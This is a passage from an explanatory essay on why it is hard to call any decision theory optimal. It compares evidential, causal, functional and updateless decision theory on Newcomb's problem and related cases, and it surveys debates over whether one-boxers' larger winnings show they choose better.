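# Why it is hard to settle whether a decision theory is optimal

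## What does it mean for a decision procedure to be optimal?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. *A* decision theory, or decision procedure, is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, preferences and options and returns a choice. Philosophers have defended several such rules. The two best known, evidential and causal decision theory, agree about most everyday choices but disagree when someone has predicted what the agent will do and has already acted on the prediction. Functional and updateless decision theory, both developed this century, are attempts to improve on them. Supporters of each rule claim that it does better than its rivals. The strongest version of this claim is that the rule is optimal, meaning that no agent could do better by following another.

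It is hard to test whether a decision rule is optimal because each rule has its own method for computing how good an act is, and its own choices are best by that method. A neutral comparison needs a measure that presupposes none of the rules, and decision theorists have not agreed on one.

### Decision problems and expected utility

A decision problem consists of acts, states, outcomes, utilities and beliefs. The acts are the agent's options. The states are the ways the world might be that affect the outcome, and exactly one of them is actual. An act and a state together determine an outcome. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. The agent's beliefs take the form of probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The standard advice is to choose an act whose expected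 utility is at least as high as that of any other.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* concerns a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is a waste of effort, and if he is going to fail it is a waste of effort too, so he should not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying raises the chance of passing. Suppose that passing is worth 10, that the effort of studying costs 2, and that studying lifts the chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 = 3. The calculation uses a different probability of passing for each act, and the general formula has to allow for that:

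EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S), summed over the states S

The difficulty is that "P(S if A)", the probability of the state if the agent performs the act, can be read in two ways. One reading is the conditional probability P(S | A), which equals P(S and A) divided by P(A). This is how probable the state is once we learn that the agent performs the act. The other reading is how probable the state would be as a result of the act. The two readings agree in the student's case, since his studying is evidence that he will pass only because it helps him pass. But an act can also be evidence for a state without influencing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, although the first toss has no influence on the second. When an act is related to a state in this way, the two readings can rank the acts differently, and the instruction to maximise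 expected utility then does not determine which act to choose.

The axioms behind expected utility do not determine which expectation to maximise. Decision theorists often justify the use of probabilities and utilities with a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain constraints, such as transitivity, chooses as if maximising some expected utility. James Joyce proved a very general theorem of this kind in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it yields either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula.

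### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives this version. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left, and the agent knows all of this. Here and below, a predictor is anything that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Dollars stand for units of utility, so a second million counts for as much as the first.

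| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Read P(S if A) as a conditional probability, and take the predictor to be 99% accurate with one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The expectations are then:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

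One-boxing comes out ahead by $979,000, and it would still come out ahead with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000 × p, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p. One-boxing is worth more when p is greater than 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05%. This threshold is barely above chance because the clear box holds so little compared with what the opaque box may hold. With $500,000 in the clear box, the threshold would rise to 75%.

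The argument for two-boxing does not depend on how accurate the predictor is. Box B already either contains the million or is empty. If it contains the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only box B pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking only box B pays nothing. One act dominates another when it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, so two-boxing dominates, paying exactly $1,000 more in each state. Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between the principle of choosing the dominant act and the principle of maximising expected utility.

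The student's bad argument against studying had the same form, so dominance reasoning is not safe in general. It is safe when the states do not depend on the act, but whether the student passes does depend on whether he studies. Two-boxers and one-boxers disagree about whether the prediction depends on the agent's choice in the relevant sense. The choice does not cause the prediction, which was made earlier, yet the two almost always match. Two-boxers hold that causal independence is enough to justify the argument, while one-boxers hold that it is not enough when the agent can count on the match.

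A problem is Newcomb-like when the agent's choice is evidence about something it does not cause. This can happen without a highly accurate predictor. In medical versions, a disease and an attractive habit share a cause, so indulging the habit is evidence of the disease but does not harm one's health. David Lewis observed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike has the same structure. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction.

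### Four rules and their verdicts

Under all four rules, the agent maximises the expected value of V, the utility of the outcome. The rules differ in what the agent supposes when evaluating an act. In the formulas below, a is an act and x is what the agent has observed before choosing.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) descends from Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965 and uses the conditional reading. The agent chooses the act that maximises

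E[V | act = a, observations = x]

This is the calculation that gave $990,000 and $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. The exception is an agent who is already certain of taking both boxes. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so this agent cannot evaluate taking one box and takes both by default. Jeffrey later added a requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is certain of making it. One-boxing fails this requirement because an agent certain of one-boxing believes that box B is very probably full and that taking both boxes would yield an extra $1,000. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, the requirement turns EDT into a two-boxing theory. "EDT" below means the version without it.

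*Causal decision theory* (CDT) grew out of a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972 and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper elaborated in print in 1978. Stalnaker proposed to replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional statement: that if the agent were to do A, S would obtain. The choice has no effect on a prediction already made. So the statement "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen one box" is exactly as probable as the plain statement that she foresaw one box. Lewis reached the same verdict in 1981 by another route. He worked with dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the agent's present acts, and he averaged over them with probabilities that stay the same whichever act the agent considers. In the notation of Judea Pearl, whose work on causal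 graphs Yudkowsky and Soares borrow, the CDT agent maximises

E[V | do(act = a), observations = x]

The operator "do" sets one variable in the agent's model of the world, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The contents of box B are not downstream of the agent's choice. If q is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. An agent who foresees this reasoning will expect the predictor to have foreseen it too, so it will put q near 0.01 and still take both.

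*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in their 2017 paper, relies on a relation broader than causation and narrower than correlation. Suppose two calculators of different design, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, are each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both are computing the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case, so what a scribe copies from a calculator's display depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not enough, since if both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would still have left the one in Tokyo pink.

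The predictor in Newcomb's problem is to the agent roughly what one calculator is to the other. She has a model of how the agent decides, and so far as the model is accurate, her forecast and the agent's choice are outputs of the same function. The FDT agent therefore intervenes on the output of the decision function, where the CDT agent intervenes on the physical act:

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

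Here P is the agent's probabilities and G is a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependences. The observations x are an input to the function, whereas a CDT agent conditions on them. Setting the output to "one box" fixes the agent's act and also raises the probability of a full box to 0.99, while setting it to "two boxes" lowers that probability to 0.01. The expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so the FDT agent takes one box. EDT gives the same values by different reasoning. An EDT agent considers every correlation between its act and the rest of the world, including those involving pink calculators, while an FDT agent considers only those that rest on subjunctive dependence.

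The formula assumes that the graph G is already given. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for logical dependences, a gap they call perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The formula also raises a conceptual problem, because logic determines what a function returns on a fixed input, so an agent who imagines it returning something else is imagining an impossibility. Much of the criticism of FDT concerns subjunctive dependence and which processes it relates.

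*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is older than FDT. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed it as a design for the decision algorithm of an AI that has access to its own source code and regards the universe as a program, or a range of possible programs, in which the algorithm runs. An agent who learns something ordinarily discards the possibilities that conflict with it and rescales the probabilities of the others. Dai left this step out. His agent keeps its original probabilities, the prior, and considers what would follow in all the programs it cares about if it returned one output or another to the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the proposal out formally. In the first version, UDT1, an agent with input x returns the output y that maximises

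Σ M(x, y, E) × U(E), summed over the histories E

Each E is a complete record of how all the programs run, U(E) is its utility, and M(x, y, E) is the probability that E would be the true record if the algorithm returned y on input x. Dai called the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and left how it works as an open problem.

In February 2010 he replaced single outputs with policies. A policy is a plan that assigns a choice to each observation the agent might make, and an agent of the revised kind, UDT1.1, looks for the policy f that maximises

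Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over the histories E

The revised procedure chooses a policy f, which assigns an output to each possible input, without reference to the input it actually receives. It then gives the output that f assigns to that input. The revision matters when several instances of one agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive different inputs and benefit only if their outputs differ. A copy that optimises its own output in isolation has no reason to prefer either output, whereas a policy can assign a different output to each input.

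A UDT agent can still learn without explicitly updating. In Dai's example, the agent must forecast each draw from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy is to set the probability of red at each draw to the share of red among the remaining balls, as ordinary updating would. Newcomb's problem has only one input, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. If the agent's mathematical intuition puts the predictor's accuracy at 99%, the expected payoff under the prior is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. UDT is closely related to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also ranges over policies, and used single acts to keep the exposition simple.

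| Rule | What varies with the option the agent considers | Value of one box | Value of two boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Everything correlated with the act | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| CDT | Only what the act causes | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | Two boxes |
| FDT | Whatever depends on the decision function's output | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| UDT | The history of the world under each policy, by the prior | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

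In the student's case, everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. Conditioning on the act, intervening on the act and intervening on the function therefore all give the same number. Most everyday choices are like this. Horwich argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that our intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the issue between the causal and evidential theories. Decision theorists therefore rely on contrived cases and on some standard of success for scoring them.

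### Three claims that "optimal" may make

Someone who calls a rule optimal may mean that it selects the best act in the problem at hand, but which act is best depends on which expectation we use to measure it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dominance is not a neutral test, because checking whether one act dominates another requires holding something fixed while the act varies. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates if we hold the prediction fixed, but if we instead hold fixed the fact that the prediction nearly always matches the choice, an agent who switches from one box to two becomes poorer. On this view, each rule has its own notion of dominance, so appealing to dominance only restates the rule. A causal theorist can answer that the prediction really is fixed, since it lies in the past, and that the match between prediction and choice is not fixed in that sense. This answer has some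 force, but it assumes that only causal dependence matters, which the other side denies.

Optimality can also mean that agents who follow the rule get the best average result over some class of problems. Yudkowsky and Soares measure success roughly this way, by the utility one would expect an agent to attain on average if it faced a dilemma repeatedly. In the critical discussion *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says their driving idea is to judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. UDT's definition includes an average. According to the Alignment Forum entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the optimal agent is the one with the best mapping from observations to actions across a probability distribution over world-histories.

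A rule can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Whatever box B contains, two-boxers take the act that pays $1,000 more, and they average $11,000 where one-boxers average $990,000. (Whether the larger winnings show that one-boxers choose better is an old dispute of its own.)

An average also requires a class of problems and a weight for each, and the ranking of theories can depend on both. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives an agent $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that she too is right 99% of the time. Agents who follow a one-boxing theory then receive $10,000 from her on average, and CDT agents receive $990,000. If her test and Newcomb's problem are equally common in the class, the one-boxing theory averages $500,000 and CDT averages $500,500. If Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 50.03%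 of the class, the one-boxing theory has the higher average. Excluding her test as unfair would require a definition of a fair problem.

The most demanding claim is that no rival ever does better. A rule that met this standard throughout a class of problems would also have the best average over that class, however one weighted the problems. But a rule can have the best average and still lose badly in a few cases. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no rule is unbeaten on every problem, and one of their examples shows why. An agent following "alphabetical decision theory" picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule is silly, but its followers will get rich if a predictor rewards only them and punishes everyone else. One can build a similar predictor against any rule.

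A claim that a decision theory never loses must therefore be limited to a class of problems. Yudkowsky and Soares limit theirs to problems they informally call fair, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. This is weak evidence for a universal claim, because the theory's own proponents did the searching and the class they searched has no formal boundary. They do not claim to have a proof, and they admit in their conclusion that they cannot yet say whether FDT is optimal and have no formal account of what would make any decision theory optimal. They would have preferred to have a general metric for comparing theories and a simple formal criterion of fairness to test their claim systematically. Because they had neither,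 they based their case on how the three theories perform in particular dilemmas.

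## Do one-boxers' larger winnings show that they choose better?

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers have turned this taunt into the following argument against causal decision theory.

1. One-boxers end up far richer, on average, than two-boxers ($990,000 against $11,000 when the predictor is right 99% of the time).
2. An agent who faces the problem knows this before she chooses.
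3. So it is irrational for her to take both boxes.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, so if the conclusion is true, CDT gives bad advice.

The second premise is needed because riches alone prove little. Winning the lottery does not show that it was rational to buy a ticket. But luck of that kind does not explain why two-boxers end up poorer, since anyone who understands the problem can foresee that they will. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a one-boxer arguing with a two-boxer explains that she looks at averages because a single game can go either way, but the more often agents play, the more certain it becomes that their average winnings will match the expected ones.

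Concluding that one-boxers choose better because they win more requires a further principle. One candidate is that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), objects that this begs the question, because the expected return on an act is what EDT maximises. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, where one-boxers are richer supposedly because they choose rationally and two-boxers do not. Two-boxers then have to find a better explanation.

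### The two-boxers' explanation

Allan Gibbard and William Harper offered a reply for two-boxers in 1978, and James Joyce defended it in 1999. They argued that if a good predictor pays people for being predictably irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), added that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because when they chose, "there were no millions to be had". He said the predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxing, because the money is in place before the choice and the choice does not cause it to be there.

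Wells illustrates the point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which eye colour replaces the prediction. A reliable observer looks at each agent and puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent who always takes one box will usually win $1,000,000, and a green-eyed agent who always takes both will usually win $1,000. The blue-eyed agent ends up richer, even though he gives up $1,000 every time and the green-eyed agent could not have done any better. Wells holds that if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, and one-boxers tend to have the neural property it looks for, then that property explains their winnings just as eye colour does in the other case.

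An evidentialist can reply that the eye-colour case differs from Newcomb's problem. Agents know the colour of their own eyes, so taking one box gives them no new evidence about what it contains, and Wells notes that EDT recommends taking both boxes in that case. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know what the scan showed, and her choice is evidence about it.

Gibbard and Harper also used a version in which both boxes are transparent. In Gallow's telling, a player, Fred, sees $1,000,000 in one box and takes only that, leaving behind $1,000 that he can also see. The one-boxer, who found that box empty when she played this version, agrees that Fred chose badly, even though he went home richer than she did. She answers that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence, while she and the two-boxer faced the same choice in the original game. The two-boxer objects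 that the original comparison is also unfair, because the one-boxer had more money in front of her.

So both sides accept that winnings are relevant only when agents face the same choice. Schwarz illustrates this with a dinner where the host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and rotten meat or stale bread to those who have endorsed EDT. The CDT guests eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT. The two sides disagree about whether a difference in the hidden contents of a box is enough to make two choices different.

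In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) calls the two-boxers' reply the opportunity defence and argues that many philosophers are not entitled to it. He starts from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. A neurosurgeon who wants Jones to vote for a particular candidate has put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects a sign that must precede any decision to vote otherwise, the surgeon will make Jones vote for that candidate. Jones votes for the candidate on his own, so the surgeon never acts, but many philosophers hold that Jones had no opportunity to vote otherwise.

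Ahmed changes this example step by step into a Newcomb problem. Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which by itself pays nothing. If the chip detects the sign that must precede a decision to press M, the surgeon arranges for Jones to receive $1,000,000 whichever button he presses. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that if the surgeon left the voter no opportunity to vote otherwise, then the surgeon also left Jones no opportunity to press M without receiving the million. Since Jones did have an opportunity to press M, he had an opportunity to make a million. A causal theorist can avoid this conclusion by denying that the surgeon takes away the voter's opportunity. Ahmed accepts this, and claims only that one cannot hold both that the voter had no opportunity to vote otherwise and that Jones had no opportunity to make a million.

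Lewis himself did not expect the reply to persuade one-boxers. He had hoped to show that, on any view of rationality, a predictor could foreseeably enrich the irrational. That required a predictor who treats followers of EDT as Newcomb's predictor treats followers of CDT. This predictor would leave the million if and only if he foresaw a choice that is irrational according to EDT, and the agent would know this.

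Lewis proved that there can be no such predictor. Suppose that one-boxing is the irrational choice by EDT's standard. Then the predictor leaves the million for those he expects to take one box, which makes one-boxing strong evidence of a million and therefore rational by EDT's standard after all. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If neither is, he never leaves the million, and then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so one-boxing is irrational, contrary to the supposition. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that irrational choices are ever foreseeably pre-rewarded, and two-boxers can consistently affirm it. Lewis called the result a standoff. (His proof concerns rewards for the choice at hand. It does not exclude the mind reader described earlier, who pays agents for what they would do in a different problem.)

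### When is a comparison of winnings fair?

In 2018 Adam Bales proposed an explanation of the standoff. He imagines a group of people who each know whether their own hair is black or blonde and must press one of two buttons, labelled "black" and "blonde". Pressing the matching button pays $1,000,000 to people with black hair and $100 to people with blonde hair. Pressing the other button pays nothing. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that 99% of each press the matching button. Those who press "black" then average $990,000, and those who press "blonde" average $99. It would be a mistake to infer from these averages that blonde people should press "black", which would pay them nothing.

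Bales concludes that a comparison of winnings reflects how rationally people chose only if it is fair in the following sense. The agents' circumstances must be the same in every respect except their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. The hair-colour comparison fails this test because pressing a button makes no difference to the colour of one's hair. (This is a condition on comparisons between agents. Whether a decision problem is itself fair to every theory is a separate question.)

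The condition does not specify what it means to make a difference, and whether the argument against CDT succeeds in Newcomb's problem depends on that. One-boxers and two-boxers usually face different contents in the opaque box. If making a difference means causing, the agent's decision makes no difference to those contents, so the comparison is unfair and the argument fails. If it means providing evidence, the decision does make a difference, so the comparison can be fair and the argument succeeds. But anyone who adopts the evidential reading has already rejected CDT. Bales concludes that the argument ends in deadlock.

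Bales finds the same fault in a simple argument for CDT. We often advise friends not to bother with something because it won't make a difference, and a causal theorist might infer that rational choice depends on what our acts cause. This assumes that making a difference is a causal matter, which evidentialists deny. So his diagnosis favours neither one-boxing nor two-boxing. On his account, people cannot use the winnings to decide between them, because they must settle the disputed point before they can agree on which winnings to compare.

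A causal theorist who rejects total winnings as the measure might still want to say how rational choice is connected with money. Gallow's two-boxer tries several answers and settles on one based on the wealth a choice creates. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, two-boxers find on average $101,000 on the table and take all of it, while one-boxers find $901,000 and take $900,000. She proposes to calculate an option's loss by taking what the alternative would have paid, on average, in the circumstances that people who choose the option tend to face, and subtracting what the option itself pays them. One-boxing has a loss of $1,000 and two-boxing a loss of −$1,000. On her proposal, the rational choice between two options is the one with the smaller loss.

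A game with two envelopes shows the drawback of this measure most clearly. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, again 90% reliable, predicted that the player would take Y, and otherwise nothing. People who take X average $10 and would have had $20 from Y, so they lose $10 on average. People who take Y get $20 and would have averaged $90 from X, so they lose $70 on average. The measure therefore favours X, although people who take X end up with half as much money on average. Gallow's one-boxer finds this silly. The two-boxer replies that people who take Y waste more of the money available to them. But the two-boxer's measure counts only money that a choice causes someone to have, so an evidentialist has no more reason to accept it than a causal theorist has to accept total winnings.

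### Hare and Hedden's crates

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden agreed that the argument from Newcomb's problem leads to deadlock, but in 2016 they offered a variant that they thought would avoid this. Houdini, who predicts perfectly, prepares three crates and lets the agent take one. If he predicted she would take crate A, it holds $1,000,000 and B holds more. If he predicted B, A and B hold equal amounts and C holds more. If he predicted C, all three are empty.

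Hare and Hedden argue that CDT leads a rational, self-aware agent to take crate C. She can be certain that she will not take A, because taking B pays more if Houdini predicted A and the same otherwise. Since Houdini is never wrong, she can then be certain that he did not predict A. That leaves B and C as possible predictions, and taking C pays more than taking B if he predicted B and the same if he predicted C. So she takes C and gets nothing, while people who take A get a million.

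In Newcomb's problem, each side can point to a comparison on which its own choice does better. Hare and Hedden claim that causal theorists have no such comparison in the case of the three crates. On the evidential reading of fairness, C does worse than A. The causal reading requires holding the contents of the crates fixed, and someone who takes C faces three empty crates, so C does no better than A or B. Since C does worse on one reading and no better on the other, Hare and Hedden infer that there is no stalemate.

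Bales replies that the deadlock arises because C counts as a worse choice only if we reject the causal reading, which means rejecting CDT. On this account, Hare and Hedden are mistaken to think that the deadlock requires the two readings to favour opposite choices. This seems right, but a causal theorist can also say something in favour of C. Someone who takes A leaves a fuller crate B behind, and someone who takes B leaves a fuller crate C. Only someone who takes C could not have gained by choosing differently from the same crates. Hare and Hedden's example makes this defence look less attractive, since the person who takes C gets an empty crate, but does not refute it.

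### The argument turned against evidential theory

Causal theorists hold that a comparison is fair only if opportunities are equal, so they might look for a problem in which opportunities are equal and followers of EDT still end up poorer. Frank Arntzenius tried this in 2008 with a series of baseball games in which the Yankees win 90% of the time. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. Whatever she hears, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet loses less. It seems that followers of EDT will lose an average of 70 cents a game, while followers of CDT will bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents.

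As Wells explains, the comparison fails. EDT recommends the Red Sox only to people who have already heard the predictor. Among people told they will win, Red Sox bettors make more than Yankees bettors, and among people told they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose less. The claim about CDT is also doubtful, because CDT's advice to someone who knows she will lose depends on which bet she expects to make.

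Wells designed his own case to avoid both faults. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must take the box, but can choose whether to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay and has set a light accordingly. He turned the light on if the box holds the cheque and he predicted that she would take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and he predicted that she would pay. In the other two cases, he tossed a coin to decide.

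The agent makes two decisions. First she either looks at the light or pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Then she either buys the box or takes it for free.

| Plan | Cheque in box | Invoice in box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |
| Look, then buy | +$3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |
| Pay the fee, then take for free | +$4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |

Assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. Eva follows EDT and knows that she will go on doing so. Suppose she looks and the light is on. If she buys, the predictor foresaw it, and a box with the light on must then hold the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, it has a one in three chance of holding the invoice, and her expected gain is about $2,667. So she buys. If the light is off, she is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free and expects to lose about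 $3,667 by buying, so she buys then too. At the first stage, Eva can foresee that she will buy if she looks, but at that stage she would much rather take the box for free. She therefore pays $2,000 not to see the light, and loses $1,000 a round on average.

Casey follows CDT. Whatever the light shows, the contents of the box are already settled, and paying for it would leave her $3,000 worse off. She looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a round on average. Wells argues that Eva cannot explain her poverty as two-boxers in Newcomb's problem explain theirs, by pointing out that one-boxers are given full boxes. The coin fell before the predictor did anything, and Eva and Casey get the cheque equally often, so Eva is poorer because of her decisions. The case is also consistent with Lewis's proof, since nobody pre-rewards either choice.

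One objection is that Eva does worse only because she cannot bind herself. If she could commit at the outset to looking and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells answers that Casey cannot bind herself either and still does better, so this inability cannot explain why Eva ends up poorer.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells had not described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. He extracted four possible problems from the case and argued that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also presented a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up poorer.

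Part of his complaint, as Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) reports it, is that Eva and Casey are in different situations at the first stage, because Eva expects to use EDT at the second stage and Casey expects to use CDT. Wells's payoffs support the complaint, since EDT and CDT recommend the same choice at the first stage given the same expectations about the second. If Casey expected to buy the box after looking, CDT would also recommend paying the fee. If Eva expected to take the box for free, EDT would recommend keeping her money.

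They disagree only after the agent has seen the light, and then buyers do better on average, whatever the light shows.

| Second-stage choice | Light on | Average then | Light off | Average then | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 25% of rounds | +$3,000 | 75% of rounds | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take for free | 75% of rounds | +$2,667 | 25% of rounds | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

A causal theorist will object to this comparison as well. When the light is on, every buyer's box holds the cheque, but only two-thirds of non-buyers' boxes do, so buyers have better opportunities. Two-boxers have long made the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. Eva and Casey have equal opportunities if we compare them over the whole game, but their expectations differ at the first decision. If we instead compare people who have seen the same light, their opportunities differ. Wells's case therefore does not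 settle whether the two agents face the same choice.

Weatherson thinks that Ahmed's complaint, that a difference in beliefs makes Wells's comparison unfair, would make the original comparison unfair too. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty and the one-boxer believes that it is full. But the parallel is not exact, because a one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree on how probable the million is given each choice, and differ about whether the box is full only because of the choice each is making. Eva and Casey have different beliefs about a choice they have not yet reached.

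### An example in which the beliefs are the same

Weatherson therefore constructed a case without that difference. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin hears the announcement and guesses how it landed. He has also predicted, almost infallibly, the agent's plan for heads and for tails. If the plan is to say the same thing either way, or if the announcement surprises him, he guesses at random. The agent receives these amounts:

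| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because saying "Down" when the demon has predicted it pays 44, while saying "Up" when he has predicted that pays 34 on average. Her announcement reveals how the coin landed, so she receives 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's two-boxer, who minimises loss, says "Up" after tails too, so the demon has to guess at random and the average is 127. Before choosing after tails, both agents have the same beliefs about what they would have said after heads and what the demon would have predicted.

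Weatherson concludes that arguments from winnings support one theory in one problem and its rival in another. He does not conclude that Gallow's rule is correct, since it earns less than EDT in Newcomb's problem. (Some other versions of CDT agree with EDT in the demon's game.) If we replace the 400 in the table with any positive number below 60, followers of EDT become the richer group. Yet that number doesn't affect what to say after tails, the only point where the two agents choose differently. After tails, the follower of EDT is 10 better off on average. Her rival's advantage comes entirely from heads, when both say "Up" and he averages 220 to her 40. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that riches in Newcomb problems vindicate EDT, arguing that EDT's success does not generalise.

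Average winnings do show how followers of a theory fare in a given problem, which would matter to anyone who could decide in advance which theory to follow. They can also show that one choice is better than another when everyone agrees that the opportunities were equal. If we remove the predictor and the light from Wells's case, people who pay $3,000 for the box lose $2,000 a round, while people who take it for free gain $1,000, and everyone agrees that those who take it for free choose better. But EDT and CDT give the same advice there. When their advice differs, as in Newcomb's problem and Wells's case, their supporters also disagree about whether the comparison is fair.

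## Can any procedure do best in every fair problem?

Two-boxers explain their smaller winnings by saying that one-boxers had more money in front of them. That explanation wouldn't work in a problem where everyone finds the same money in the same boxes, whatever theory they follow. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, showed how to construct, for any decision theory, a problem of this kind in which its followers can end up poorer than someone else. If these problems are fair, no theory does best in every fair problem.

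### A problem for any theory

In the problem DP(X), where X is a decision theory, an agent must take exactly one of two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. The organiser has worked out what X recommends in this problem. He has left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it, and put $2,000 inside if X forbids taking it. The agent knows all of this. DP(CDT) is the version for causal decision theory.

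Whatever X permits, some rival theory Y has followers who do better.

| X permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of X gets | Y recommends | Follower of Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | Clear box | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or $0 | Clear box | $1,000 |

If X permits only one box, Y recommends the other, and its followers finish $1,000 ahead. If X permits both, its followers may choose at random. One who takes the clear box with probability p averages $1,000 × p, while a follower of Y gets $1,000 for certain. A follower of X who happens to be sure of taking the clear box does equally well, but she owes this to her own habits, since X would have let her take the empty one. (At this point Skalse describes the lucky follower as someone who takes the opaque box and finds $2,000. By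 his own rule, that box is empty whenever X permits taking it.)

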